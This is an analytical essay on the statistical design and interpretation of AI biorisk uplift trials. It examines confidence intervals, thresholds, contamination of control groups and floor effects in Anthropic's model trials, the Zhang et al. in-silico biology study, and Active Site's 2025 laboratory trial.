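Anthropic did not explain what its "±" figures were. They could be standard deviations of individual scores, 95% intervals for the averages, or standard errors, and the choice makes a large difference:

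| Meaning of "±" | Interval for Opus 4 | Interval for Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation, with nine people per group | 1.8 to 3.6 | 1.2 to 2.5 |
| 95% interval | 1.4 to 4.4 | 0.9 to 3.0 |
| Standard error | 0.8 to 7.6 | 0.5 to 5.3 |

All three intervals for Opus 4 include 2.8, so Anthropic was right not to treat 2.53 as safely below the threshold. Two of the three intervals for Sonnet 4 also include 2.8, so the trial may not have ruled out dangerous uplift from that model either. Anthropic had other reasons for leaving Sonnet 4 at the lower level, such as a finding by Deloitte's specialists that it performed about as well as an earlier model, Sonnet 3.7. But the trial's participants used an early version of Sonnet 4 that Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the final one, which would make the trial's result too reassuring.

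The two ratios also share a control group of eight to ten people. If those people happened to be weak planners, both ratios are too high.

The plain difference in scores is easier to interpret. Opus 4 users scored 38 points more than the control group, with an interval of about 20 to 56 points if the "±" figures are 95% intervals. So the model probably helped people write better plans, but the trial was too small to show precisely how much.

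### Why Anthropic could not rule out danger

Anthropic uses rule-out tests, where a low score shows that a model falls short of a dangerous capability, and rule-in tests, where a high score is evidence that the model has it. A model can score too high on a rule-out test to exclude the capability without scoring high enough on a rule-in test to provide evidence of it. Anthropic stressed that it had not determined that Opus 4 had reached the ASL-3 threshold, and it called the extra safeguards precautionary.

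Small trials are likely to be inconclusive. The whole 95% confidence interval for the uplift ratio must lie below 2.8 to rule out dangerous uplift, or above 5 to show it. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 13 points and the averages stayed the same, Anthropic would have needed about 117 people per group, rather than nine, to get the top of the interval for Opus 4 below 2.8.

The unreachable threshold did no harm in this case because Anthropic added safeguards when it could not rule out danger. If its policy had been to add them only when a trial reached a ratio of 5, no result could have triggered them.

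Ho and Berg also objected that Anthropic had not published the rubric or explained where the thresholds came from, so readers had to trust a company with an incentive to underreport risk. They accepted that some details might help an attacker, but the range of possible scores seems unlikely to. They also noted that written plans do not test hands-on laboratory skill. Even so, they thought Anthropic was largely justified in activating ASL-3, because the evidence made the danger plausible and could not rule it out. Anthropic's arithmetic was open to criticism partly because the company had published some numbers, whereas Ho and Berg found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not specified clear thresholds for any of their own biological tests.

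Later that year, in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), Anthropic explained that it compared Claude with the internet because that was the most easily accessible alternative. It acknowledged that written plans leave out access to materials, persistence and practical know-how, but argued that the trials showed AI could plausibly help a non-expert more than the internet does. In the system card, Anthropic called such trials much weaker proxies for real attacks, and said it had kept a similar threshold anyway to be conservative. Keeping the threshold similar is cautious if gains on paper are larger than gains in practice, but not if AI helps most with practical problems that never come up in a written plan.

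### Opus 4.5 and a near miss

Anthropic already had its most capable models under ASL-3, and next asked whether they needed ASL-4, the level for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. It changed the participants and the task to match. For Opus 4.5, it asked PhD-level experts to write a detailed protocol for a difficult virology procedure. It registered two warning signs in advance: a ratio above 2, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18 in the group with the model.

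| Model | Average score | Ratio to control group | Critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7 | 40.3% | 1.32 | 9.57 |
| Opus 4 | 49.8% | 1.82 | 8.36 |
| Opus 4.5 | 66.8% | 1.97 | 5.8 |

Opus 4.5 fell just short of the first warning sign. Its ratio implies a control score of about 33.9%. The ratio would have been 2 if the control score had been 33.4%, which would have required only one of the 11 control participants to score about six points lower. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 13 points, the 95% interval for the ratio would be about 1.5 to 2.5.

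The groups in the Opus 4.5 trial had four days, compared with two in the Opus 4 trial, and the extra time helped the control group as well. Anthropic sensibly compared each model with the control group from its own trial. But the higher control score also lowered the maximum possible ratio from about 3.7 to 2.9. The gain from using the model rose by almost half, from 22 points to 33, while the ratio rose by only 8%.

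Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.5 did not need ASL-4 safeguards, and listed this trial among its reasons. Yet Opus 4 had been too close to rule out at 90% of its lower threshold, and Opus 4.5 reached 98% of its threshold. Anthropic argued that the new thresholds were highly conservative, because even one critical failure would probably make a protocol unworkable and the average was 5.8. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on the number of failures, and the ratio adds little to it.

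### Counting failures instead of scores

For Opus 4.6, the virology threshold no longer included a ratio. Anthropic also lowered the failure threshold from 4.5 to 1.8, making it harder to reach, after what it described as further analysis and consultation with experts. The change made no difference to Opus 4.6, whose users averaged 6.6 failures. In the next trial, users of Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, which would have been a warning sign under the old threshold but was not under the new one.

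One argument for the change is that the old threshold would raise an alarm while almost every protocol was still unworkable. If each of the 18 possible failures is equally likely and they occur independently, only about 0.6% of protocols would have none at the old threshold's average of 4.5 failures, compared with about 15% at the new threshold's average of 1.8. But by the time a model reached the new threshold, roughly one expert in seven might already be writing a protocol without a critical failure, which is late for a warning. Real failures probably cluster in the weaker protocols, so the share without any could be even higher.

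Anthropic published the new threshold before the Mythos Preview result, which is much better than changing the threshold afterwards. Reporting the result against both the old and new thresholds would have been better still.

Counting failures in the treatment group alone avoids the instability of a ratio, but it doesn't measure uplift. Excellent virologists might make few mistakes with only the internet, and a threshold based on those failures would treat their skill as help from the model. Anthropic can reasonably care about total capability, since an attack depends on what people can do with the model, including what they could have done without it.

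In the Opus 4.6 results, Anthropic also revised the earlier Opus 4.5 group's average score from 66.8% to 61%, and its failures from 5.8 to 5.6, without explaining the changes there. With the original control score, the ratio would fall from 1.97 to 1.80. The Opus 4.5 group had been about one point short of a ratio of 2, so a revision of almost six points suggests that the scoring was too imprecise to support that threshold.

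Opus 4.6 users scored 52%, lower than users of the older model. Anthropic suggested that differences between the trials might explain part of the gap, since the Opus 4.6 groups had three days rather than four. It later said that participants in both trials had 16 working hours, so the extra day only spread the work out. Chance could also explain the gap, since each group had about ten people.

A second trial of Opus 4.6 combined relative and absolute criteria. Twenty people with PhDs in molecular biology had up to 20 hours to design new biological workflows, some with the model and some with only the internet. Anthropic had registered that it would look for a significant difference between the groups and for at least some participants who fully succeeded. The model-assisted group scored about twice as high as the control group, but the graders did not broadly judge any plan to be highly creative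 or likely to succeed. This design keeps a control group but does not rely on a ratio alone. Its weakness is that when successes are rare, whether one of about ten people succeeds is largely luck.

By this point Anthropic was relying more on judgement. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 repeated an earlier warning that "confidently ruling out these thresholds is becoming increasingly difficult".

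### Reused and missing control groups

The virology trial for Mythos Preview compared 12 people using that model with 10 using Opus 4.6 and 6 controls using only the internet. The Opus 4.6 group averaged 6.6 failures, the same as in the earlier results, so Anthropic appears to have reused that group. The controls may also have come from the earlier trial, but Anthropic did not say.

Reusing a control group saves money and requires fewer scarce experts, but random assignment no longer makes the groups comparable. Later recruits may be more skilled, markers may become stricter, and the internet changes, especially as AI answers spread through search results. Researchers can check for some of these differences by having the same markers score old and new plans together without knowing which are which. They can also recruit a few new control participants for each trial and check whether the new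 and old controls score about the same.

Another problem is that the control group had only six participants, compared with 12 Mythos Preview users. If scores vary equally in both groups, the control group contributes two-thirds of the variance in the estimated difference between them. When two treatment groups share a control group, the most efficient design makes the control group about 1.4 times as large as each treatment group. Anthropic's control group was half the size of its larger treatment group. Anthropic still reported that Mythos Preview users wrote significantly better protocols than the control group, which suggests a large effect.

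Some later exercises had no control group. In another Mythos Preview trial, ten people used the model to develop catastrophic biological scenarios, and outside experts judged how much it had helped them. The experts had to imagine what each person would have written without the model.

Anthropic ran a chemistry trial of Mythos 5, which the public can use with added safeguards as Fable 5. Seven people used the model and three used only the internet. Anthropic reported "significant uplift". In a trial this small, a standard rank test gives a p-value below 0.05 only if the model users outperform the internet-only users in at least 20 of the 21 possible pairings between the two groups.

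The exercise that Anthropic considered its strongest single sign of danger from Mythos 5 compared specialists in plant disease with general biologists. Three biologists of each kind were each paired with an expert in using AI, and all six teams had the model while they designed a way to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the three generalist teams did better than every specialist team, which Anthropic took as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But if specialist knowledge made no difference to this task, generalist teams would take the top two places by chance one time in five. No teams worked without the model, so the exercise can't show whether the specialists had an advantage to begin with.

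When Anthropic repeated the exercise for Mythos 5.1, with two specialist teams and three generalist teams, the specialists did slightly better, but graders could not reliably tell the two groups' submissions apart. Anthropic again concluded that the model had largely closed the gap. This is plausible. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but their opinion is a weak substitute for a comparison. Anthropic also said it might skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier, since these are unlikely to change its assessment.

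Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons changed over the same period. It had covered models that could "significantly help" capable attackers. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic noted that many models already met this threshold, read literally, by making people more productive in general, and that it would probably revise the wording. The newer version covers models that can stand in for the scarce specialists whose expertise is currently the main barrier. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, objected that the new threshold was strictly harder to cross, and that Anthropic had weakened its policy while calling the change a clarification. The old wording was too broad to separate one model from another, but narrowing a threshold as a company's models approach it makes the company's reassurance less convincing. Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be borderline even under the new version.

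To test the new threshold, whether a model can replace specialists, researchers would also need a different trial, comparing generalists who have the model with specialists who don't. Adding a group of generalists without the model would show how much of the gap between generalists and specialists the model had closed.

### Keeping scores away from the ceiling

Anthropic's small laboratory pilot in 2024 had a ceiling effect. Eight people carried out basic biology procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic found no evidence of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those without Claude, so there was little room for the model to help. Anthropic took the control group's success as a hint that practical know-how might be less of a barrier than many experts think. It acknowledged that the pilot was weak evidence about uplift either way, and later co-sponsored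 a larger study.

A pilot is a cheap way to find such problems. Researchers can give the task to a few people without AI, and to a few specialists to estimate the highest realistic score. If specialists average 80%, a ratio of 5 is achievable only if the control group scores 16% or less. Otherwise the researchers need a harder task or a different threshold. A harder task brings the opposite risk, a floor effect, of which Active Site's laboratory trial is an example.

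Another approach is to use a scale with a higher ceiling. A rubric can include steps that even specialists usually miss, so that a strong treatment group still has marks to gain. Markers can also compare plans in pairs, which lets them rank two excellent plans that would both get full marks.

Researchers can also measure time to completion, which has no ceiling. In the Mythos 5 exercise, graders estimated that the work teams did in 16 hours would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. At the average estimate of 72.5 days, the teams were about 36 times faster. To measure the speed-up properly, researchers would have to time a control group on the same task, with a fixed standard for completion that people can meet. None of the participants in the Mythos Preview virology trial produced a complete protocol in 16 hours, so researchers could not have compared how long complete protocols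 took, but the time to finish an early section might have shown a clear difference.

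## The 2026 computer-based biology study: keeping AI out of the control group

A trial that compares people with and without AI only works if the control group doesn't use it. This is now hard to ensure, because chatbots are free and search engines show AI summaries to people who never asked for them. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, which tested whether AI helped beginners solve biology problems on a computer. They found a large effect. Contamination, the use of AI by control participants, is very unlikely to have created that effect, but it could easily hide a smaller one.

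### Fifty-seven beginners and eight sets of tasks

The study had 57 participants with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten of them, mostly from fields such as English, film and psychology, spent two months working through six sets of written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks with only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. The researchers randomly assigned each to work with or without AI, usually on a single coding task from the remaining two sets.

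Time limits ranged from 90 minutes for a multiple-choice question to 13 hours for a long virology design task. Participants with AI could consult several models and compare their answers. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 was added halfway through, but only 11% of participants used it.

Accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, a risk ratio of about 3.4. Zhang and colleagues describe this as "4.16×" more accurate, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but those figures are odds ratios. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an odds ratio is further from 1 than the risk ratio.

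| Task | Internet only | With AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.6 points | 5.4 |
| Practical work with human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 30.9 points | 4.0 |
| One of three short coding tasks | 16.7% | 77.8% | 61.1 points | 4.7 |
| Long virology design task | 58.2% | 53.4% | −4.8 points | 0.9 |

Nobody in either group scored any points on another of the short coding tasks, which is a floor effect. The written sets contained 206 questions, but only ten people answered them, so the results are better evidence about these questions than about beginners in general.

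Experts had also answered four of the sets without AI, and the beginners with AI beat them on three. On virology troubleshooting, for example, the experts scored 22.2%. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the beginners had up to 90 minutes on sets like this one. The comparison therefore shows that beginners with AI can match experts who have much less time.

The best model working alone usually did better than the beginners who were using AI. On molecular biology, models alone scored 49%, compared with 25% for the beginners with AI. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, where the beginners with AI scored 28% and the best model 21%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model is especially valuable on open-ended problems. The evidence is thin, because the set had 18 questions and the gap is about one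 question. A few participants also found questions from this set posted online in full, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

The claim about safeguards is also weaker than it sounds. Scale AI, which led the study, wrote in its summary that nearly 90% of participants reported no meaningful barriers to getting sensitive information. That figure is the share of participants whose notes didn't mention difficulty getting past safeguards, so someone who met a refusal and didn't write about it would be counted as having had no difficulty.

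### How well the control group was sealed off

Control participants could search the internet but not use language models. The researchers told them to use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out AI summaries. The study's platform logged every request to its models, and the task sets had code names to make cheating harder. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that people might have used AI outside the platform. They argued that most of those doing written tasks had little reason to cheat, because they were staff who worked in person for hourly pay, with no bonus for correct answers.

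These measures rely heavily on trust. The study platform's log can't show what someone does on a phone, and the argument about pay doesn't apply to the 47 programmers. Zhang and colleagues don't estimate how many control participants used AI.

An automated analysis of participants' notes recorded "LLM refusal" for 22% of the control group and 25% of the treatment group. The control group should have had no refusals, because its participants were not supposed to use a model. The analysis may have mislabeled sentences in which people wrote that they couldn't do something. Reading those notes would have been an easy way to check whether control participants had used a model.

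The scores put an upper limit on contamination for some tasks. Suppose that secret use of AI helps as much as permitted use, and that nobody could answer a virology troubleshooting question without it. The control group's 5.1% would then come entirely from people using AI, who would succeed 27.7% of the time, so they would have used AI on 18% of control attempts (5.1/27.7). Any success without AI would make that share smaller. The same calculation gives a maximum of 25% for the pathogen questions. At the 18% maximum, the true gain on virology troubleshooting would be 27.7 percentage points instead of the measured 22.6, so contamination would have made the effect look too small.

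On the long virology task, however, both groups did about equally well, so the scores are compatible with any amount of secret AI use in the control group. Such contamination could have hidden an effect, but so could other features of the task. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, so the AI had less to add. Only about 15 people attempted the task, and the instructions left out a required part of one question.

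### How contamination dilutes an effect

Suppose AI raises the chance of completing a task from 10% to 20%, but 20% of the control group secretly uses it and 15% of the treatment group never does.

- **Control group:** 10% + 0.20 × 10 points = 12%
- **Treatment group:** 10% + 0.85 × 10 points = 18.5%

Researchers would measure a gain of 6.5 points, although the AI adds 10. The general formula is:

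measured gain = (u_T − u_C) × true gain

Here u_T is the share of the treatment group that uses AI and u_C is the share of the control group that does. Only the difference between the two matters. With a true gain of 10 points, the measured gain would be:

| Control participants who use AI | Everyone in the treatment group uses AI | 85% use it | 70% use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 points | 8.5 points | 7 points |
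| 20% | 8 points | 6.5 points | 5 points |
| 40% | 6 points | 4.5 points | 3 points |

Each percentage point of non-use in the treatment group therefore weakens the comparison as much as a percentage point of contamination in the control group. Non-use was probably rare in the study by Zhang and colleagues, where 93.5% of participants with AI described using it for research. It is a greater concern in trials that only offer people a model, as OpenAI's GPT-4 study did.

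Dilution also makes a real effect harder to detect. With 200 people per group and no leaks, we would expect 20 passes in the control group and 40 in the treatment group, which gives a p-value of about 0.005. With the leaks in the example, we would expect 24 and 37 passes. The p-value would then be about 0.07, and the researchers would report no significant difference. To restore 80% power, they would need about 480 people per group instead of 200.

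Contamination of the control group usually favours a finding of safety, but it can do the reverse if control participants secretly consult a poor chatbot that misleads them. A company that hopes to show that its model gives little extra help has no commercial reason to be strict about keeping AI out of the control group.

### Analysing a trial after a leak

Some of the experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues proposed removing control participants who were caught using AI. Removing them undoes some of the fairness of the comparison that random assignment created, because people don't break rules at random.

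Suppose everyone in the treatment group uses the AI and 20% of them pass. Of 200 control participants, 20 would pass without AI, but 40 cheat by using it and are excluded from the analysis. If the cheaters are mostly strugglers, only one of whom would have passed unaided, 19 of the remaining 160 participants pass (11.9%) and the measured gain is 8.1 points. If the cheaters are the most resourceful people in the group, ten of whom would have passed unaided, only 10 of the remaining 160 pass (6.3%) and the measured gain is 13.8 points. The true gain is 10 points in both cases, and the researchers cannot tell which case they are in.

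An intention-to-treat analysis keeps everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends it as the main analysis. In the first example it gives 6.5 points, which correctly measures how much being assigned to the AI group changed results in this trial, where some people ignored their assignment. A safety decision usually depends instead on how much AI helps people who use it, compared with people who have no AI.

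To estimate that, researchers can reverse the formula and divide the measured gain by the difference in use:

6.5 / (0.85 − 0.20) = 10 points

Economists call this an instrumental variables estimate. Słoczyński, Sun and Uysal (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Instrumental Variables Methods with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, illustrate it with a lottery in Oregon that gave low-income adults the chance to apply for public health insurance. Not all the winners enrolled, so comparing winners with losers understated the effect of being insured. The correction depends on four assumptions:

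- **Independence:** Assignment is as good as random.
- **Exclusion:** Assignment affects results only through the use of AI. This fails if control participants stop trying because they resent their group, or if only the treatment group gets training that happens to teach some biology.
- **Relevance:** Assignment changes whether at least some people use AI. If it barely does, researchers are dividing by a number close to zero and small errors become enormous.
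- **Monotonicity:** Nobody does the opposite of what they are told, using AI only when it is forbidden.

Random assignment satisfies the first assumption, and researchers can test the third with data on use. The last seems likely to hold in most uplift trials. Exclusion is the main concern, because participants always know which group they are in.

Even when all four hold, the estimate covers only the people who follow their assignment, known as compliers, who make up 65% of participants in the example. Another 20% would use AI in either group and 15% would use it in neither, so the trial can't measure AI's effect on them. This could matter a great deal for safety, because the people who use AI even when told not to may most resemble a determined attacker. If AI raised their success by 30 points and everyone else's by 10, the measured gain would still be 6.5 points and the corrected gain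 10, but the average gain if everyone used AI would be 14.

The formula also treats use as yes or no. *Principles and Guidelines* suggests a cut-off, such as using the assigned AI on more than 80% of tasks. Someone in the treatment group who used it on half the tasks would then count as a non-user despite getting some benefit, and the correction would be too large. Uncounted light use in the control group would make it too small.

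A trial may also give different kinds of people different chances of getting the AI, such as half of the beginners and a third of the experts. The standard regression then gives extra weight to the groups where the chance is closest to 50%. This weighting made almost no difference in the full Oregon data. But in a subset of 58 people, about the size of many uplift trials, Słoczyński and colleagues got estimates of 2.3, 2.8 and 4.0 extra medical visits from three ways of adjusting for such groups. They recommend the method that gave 4.0, because it weights each group by its number of compliers.

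The correction does not restore the precision lost when people in the control group used AI. With 200 people per group, the 95% interval for the 6.5-point gain runs from about −0.5 to 13.5 points. Dividing by 0.65 widens it to about −0.8 to 20.8 points, even if the researchers know exactly how many people used AI. The statistical significance is unchanged, but the result is less reassuring because the interval now includes larger gains. If the margin for a meaningful uplift were 15 points, the uncorrected interval would appear to rule one out and the corrected interval would not. For a safety claim, researchers should therefore report both intervals and be wary of any conclusion that only the uncorrected one supports.

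The division works for differences but not for ratios. The diluted risk ratio in the example is 1.54. Dividing that by 0.65 gives 2.4, although the true ratio is 2.

### Leaks that are not cheating

A control participant can follow every rule and still get help from AI. Google's "Web" tab removes the AI summary at the top of the results, but a language model may have written some of the pages listed. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns about both AI summaries and AI-written pages, and suggests that researchers might restrict which search engines and websites the control group can use.

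AI help can also reach the control group through other people. Someone in the treatment group might pass on a useful approach over lunch. Paskov and colleagues call this spillover, and distinguish it from contamination, where control participants use the tool themselves. The risk is greatest in classrooms and shared laboratories, where people talk about their work.

Ten people in the study by Zhang and colleagues alternated between conditions, which also introduced the carry-over problem of crossover trials. Blocking websites does not prevent this problem.

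The correction described above can't account for these leaks because it requires researchers to know who used AI. Nobody can log how many of the pages a person read were written by AI, and most of the control group may have read a few.

### The internet of 2023 or the tools of today

Whether such help counts as a leak depends on what the control group is meant to represent. It could be people using an earlier internet, such as the "2023 level online resources" that *STREAM* gives as an example, or people using today's public tools, including AI.

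Suppose that 10% of beginners could complete a task with the internet of 2023, 16% with today's public tools and 20% with a new model. The uplift is 10 percentage points if the control group uses the 2023 internet, and 4 if it uses today's public tools. The 10 points measure how much easier AI as a whole has made the task, which matters for whether society needs better defences. The 4 points measure what releasing this model would add, assuming that the other tools remain available. A developer could cite the 4 points as evidence that the release is safe while a critic cites the 10 as evidence that AI is dangerous, and both figures would be correct.

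Each choice has practical drawbacks. The internet of 2023 no longer exists, and a control group restricted to an imitation of it becomes more artificial every year. A control group with today's tools is easier to run, because participants' use of public chatbots is part of the design and, if the new model is unreleased, they can't access it. But the result goes out of date as soon as the public tools improve, which brings back the "boiling frog" problem.

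One expert told Paskov and colleagues that uplift is "always relative to something", noting that programmers had code-completion software long before they had AI assistants. The experts wanted researchers to state which tools the control group had and why that comparison suited the decision the trial was meant to inform. A trial with three groups could compare the new model with both no AI and the current public tools, but would need 50% more people than a trial with two groups of the same size.

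In the long virology task, the choice of what participants could use involved more than AI. Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the key paper, so they tested whether AI helped people interpret it but did not test whether AI helped people find it. Finding the paper may be the harder part for a beginner.

### What developers should report

*STREAM* has 28 criteria for judging how clearly a developer reports a chemical or biological evaluation, each scored as a full point, half a point or nothing. Several would improve any uplift trial. Under these, developers should say what results would have changed their conclusion and whether they registered this in advance, how long their staff had to consider the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed about what the results meant.

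*Principles and Guidelines* says that the standard's scored criteria apply only to tests of models alone, not to trials with people, but an appendix offers preliminary advice on such trials, based on interviews with researchers who had run them. The appendix says developers should report how they recruited participants and chose the task, which models and safeguards the treatment group had, and what AI training people received. They should also describe what they did to prevent rule-breaking and contamination, mention notable cases, and discuss how these may have affected the results.

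Zhang and colleagues follow most of this advice on contamination, since they describe their precautions and admit the gaps. But readers can't correct the results for contamination without knowing the share of each group that used AI, which the appendix does not specifically call for. A future version of the standard should call for both shares and an explanation of how the researchers measured them.

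### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking AI sites or lending restricted laptops | Stops casual use | Misses phones and AI-written pages |
| Proctoring | Can catch phones and second screens | Expensive, and no help after hours |
| Logs and monitored devices | Measure use in both groups | Miss private devices |
| Penalty-free disclosure | Can reveal use that no device recorded | Depends on honesty and memory |
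| Keeping the groups apart | Limits spillover | Doesn't stop people using their own AI |

Proctoring suits short sessions, such as those OpenAI proctored in its GPT-4 study, but it is less practical in a trial that lasts for weeks. Network blocks alone are not enough. Active Site used them in its 2025 laboratory trial, and four control participants still admitted to using AI.

Some experts described to Paskov and colleagues an "amnesty" that lets participants confess to using AI after the study without losing pay. The experts saw this as a way to identify data to exclude, but it seems better to keep those participants in the main analysis and use their answers to estimate u_C. Since some people won't confess, the estimate is a minimum, and researchers can repeat the correction with higher values to see whether their conclusion still holds.

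No single method can prevent or detect all AI use, so a long trial probably needs blocks to prevent most of it, logs to measure use on the study's devices, and an amnesty to encourage participants to report the rest.

A bonus for success gives control participants a reason to cheat by using AI, so Zhang and colleagues saw hourly pay as a protection. But real attackers may be highly motivated, and *STREAM* suggests imitating this with bonuses for reaching milestones. Without bonuses, people may give up early, especially when they face hours of searching through papers they barely understand. Participants in this study could stop once they felt they weren't making progress. If those without AI gave up sooner, hourly pay would have made the uplift look larger, while any secret use of AI would have made it look smaller. Trials that offer bonuses therefore need stricter monitoring, and trials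 that don't should record how long each group kept trying.

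## Active Site's laboratory trial of 2025: too few successes to compare

Zhang and colleagues found that AI more than tripled beginners' accuracy on biology problems they could solve at a computer. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that tests what AI can do in biology, ran a trial in which beginners did laboratory work by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. Nine successes are too few to show how much AI helped, but they do rule out the very large gain the researchers had planned for.

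### How the trial worked

The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their tasks modelled the steps for building a virus from a known genetic sequence, but the researchers used low-risk materials and made sure the tasks did not combine into a working procedure.

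The trial had five tasks, starting with a warm-up with pipettes. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive and growing (cell culture), joining pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. The fifth task involved measuring RNA. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked.

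Everyone had four hours of training in using AI. An independent statistician then randomly assigned people to the two groups, separately for the morning and afternoon sessions. The treatment group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. The control group could use the internet, but the researchers blocked AI tools on its devices and network. Four control participants admitted to using AI, and seven didn't say whether they had. Even if all 11 had used it freely, they would make up 14% of the group, too few to hide a large effect.

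Two coordinators who took no part in the assessment collected the samples under code names and mixed the groups together, so the scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. Most tasks had a measurable result, such as the share of cells still alive, so the trial avoided a weakness of OpenAI's GPT-4 study, where a longer answer could earn a better mark.

### Nine successes among 153 people

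The risk ratio for completing all three core tasks was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The risk difference was −1.4 percentage points.

The usual interval for a risk difference extends equally far in both directions, which works badly when success rates are close to zero. Hong and colleagues used Newcombe's method, which starts from a separate, lopsided interval for each group:

- **With AI:** 4/77 = 5.2%, interval 2.0% to 12.6%
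- **Internet only:** 5/76 = 6.6%, interval 2.8% to 14.5%

The difference is largest when the AI group's true rate is near the top of its interval and the control group's is near the bottom. Newcombe's method combines those two distances, and then does the reverse for the lower limit:

upper limit = −1.4 + √((12.6 − 5.2)² + (6.6 − 2.8)²) = +6.9 points

lower limit = −1.4 − √((5.2 − 2.0)² + (14.5 − 6.6)²) = −9.9 points

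The data are therefore compatible with AI lowering the success rate by almost ten percentage points or raising it by seven. Which effects this rules out depends on whether they are measured in points or as ratios. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the outcome, including 30 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions. The table compares their median forecasts with the figures Active Site used to plan the trial.

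| | Internet only | With AI | Gain in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active Site's plan | 18.8% | 40.4% | 21.6 | 2.15 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 | 2.25 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 | 2.00 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 | 1.33 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.79 |

Every predicted gain in percentage points is above the upper limit of 6.9, but every predicted ratio is below the upper limit of 2.62. The trial therefore excludes the planned gain of 21.6 points but not a doubling, because doubling a rate of 6.6% adds only 6.6 points. This result would have passed a non-inferiority test with a margin of ten points but failed one with a margin of a twofold increase.

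Different results for a few participants could also have changed the ratio substantially. Active Site wrote in its summary that "one or two lucky participants can swing the result". With two more successes in the AI group and two fewer in the control group, the ratio would have been almost 2.

The trial estimates how often beginners succeed with AI more precisely than it estimates how much AI helps them. The upper end of the interval for the AI group is 12.6%, so the great majority of similar beginners would probably have failed under these conditions, with or without help from the models of the time.

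### Why the trial had so little power

The trial had a floor effect. About 94% of participants failed to complete the core tasks, and the main outcome does not distinguish those who never got started from those who missed by a single step.

Hong and colleagues calculated that, at the control group's actual success rate of 6.6%, the trial had only 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 (a rise to about 12.3%) and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3. With five successes in the control group, the AI group would have needed 13 for a significant result, a risk ratio of about 2.6.

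The rarer success is, the more people a trial needs to detect the same ratio. For a one-sided test like Active Site's, with 80% power to detect a doubling, the approximate numbers are:

| Control group's success rate | Rate if AI doubles it | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 18.8% (planned) | 37.6% | 68 |
| 12% (forecast) | 24% | 124 |
| 6.6% (observed) | 13.2% | 250 |
| 2% | 4% | 900 |

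The planning figures came from simulations based on a pilot. Active Site had assumed that 53% of the control group would succeed at cell culture, 58.5% at cloning and 42% at virus production. The actual rates were 55%, 18% and 12%, so the assumptions for cloning and virus production were far too high. Hong and colleagues wrote that cell culture, which they said many people think takes a mentor to learn, went much better than anticipated, but their own planning figure for it was only two percentage points too low.

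The few successes also came from unusually capable people. If success at cloning had been unrelated to success at virus production, about two people in each group would have managed both, but at least five did in one group and at least four in the other. Scores on a non-verbal reasoning test given at the end of the trial predicted success at cell culture, with each additional standard deviation associated with 1.9 times the odds. Giving the test before the trial and balancing the groups by score would have made the comparison fairer.

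More participants would have reduced the noise, but the trial would still have missed any help that fell short of a complete success. A low success rate also makes the same improvement in skill harder to detect, as the cell culture results illustrate. In cell culture, 55.3% of the control group and 68.8% of the AI group succeeded. If skill follows a bell curve, that gap is equivalent to raising everyone's skill by 0.36 standard deviations. The same improvement in the skill needed for the whole sequence would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12.5%, a gain of about six points rather than 13.5. This trial would have missed a gain of that size about two times in three.

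### Results on the separate tasks

| Task | Internet only | With AI | Risk ratio (95% interval) | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 0.33 |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.059 |
| Cloning | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.75 |
| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.19 |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.29 |

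The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was significant. The difference in cell culture came closest, and it became significant when Hong and colleagues looked only at the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. Among them, 79.7% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without it (p = 0.025).

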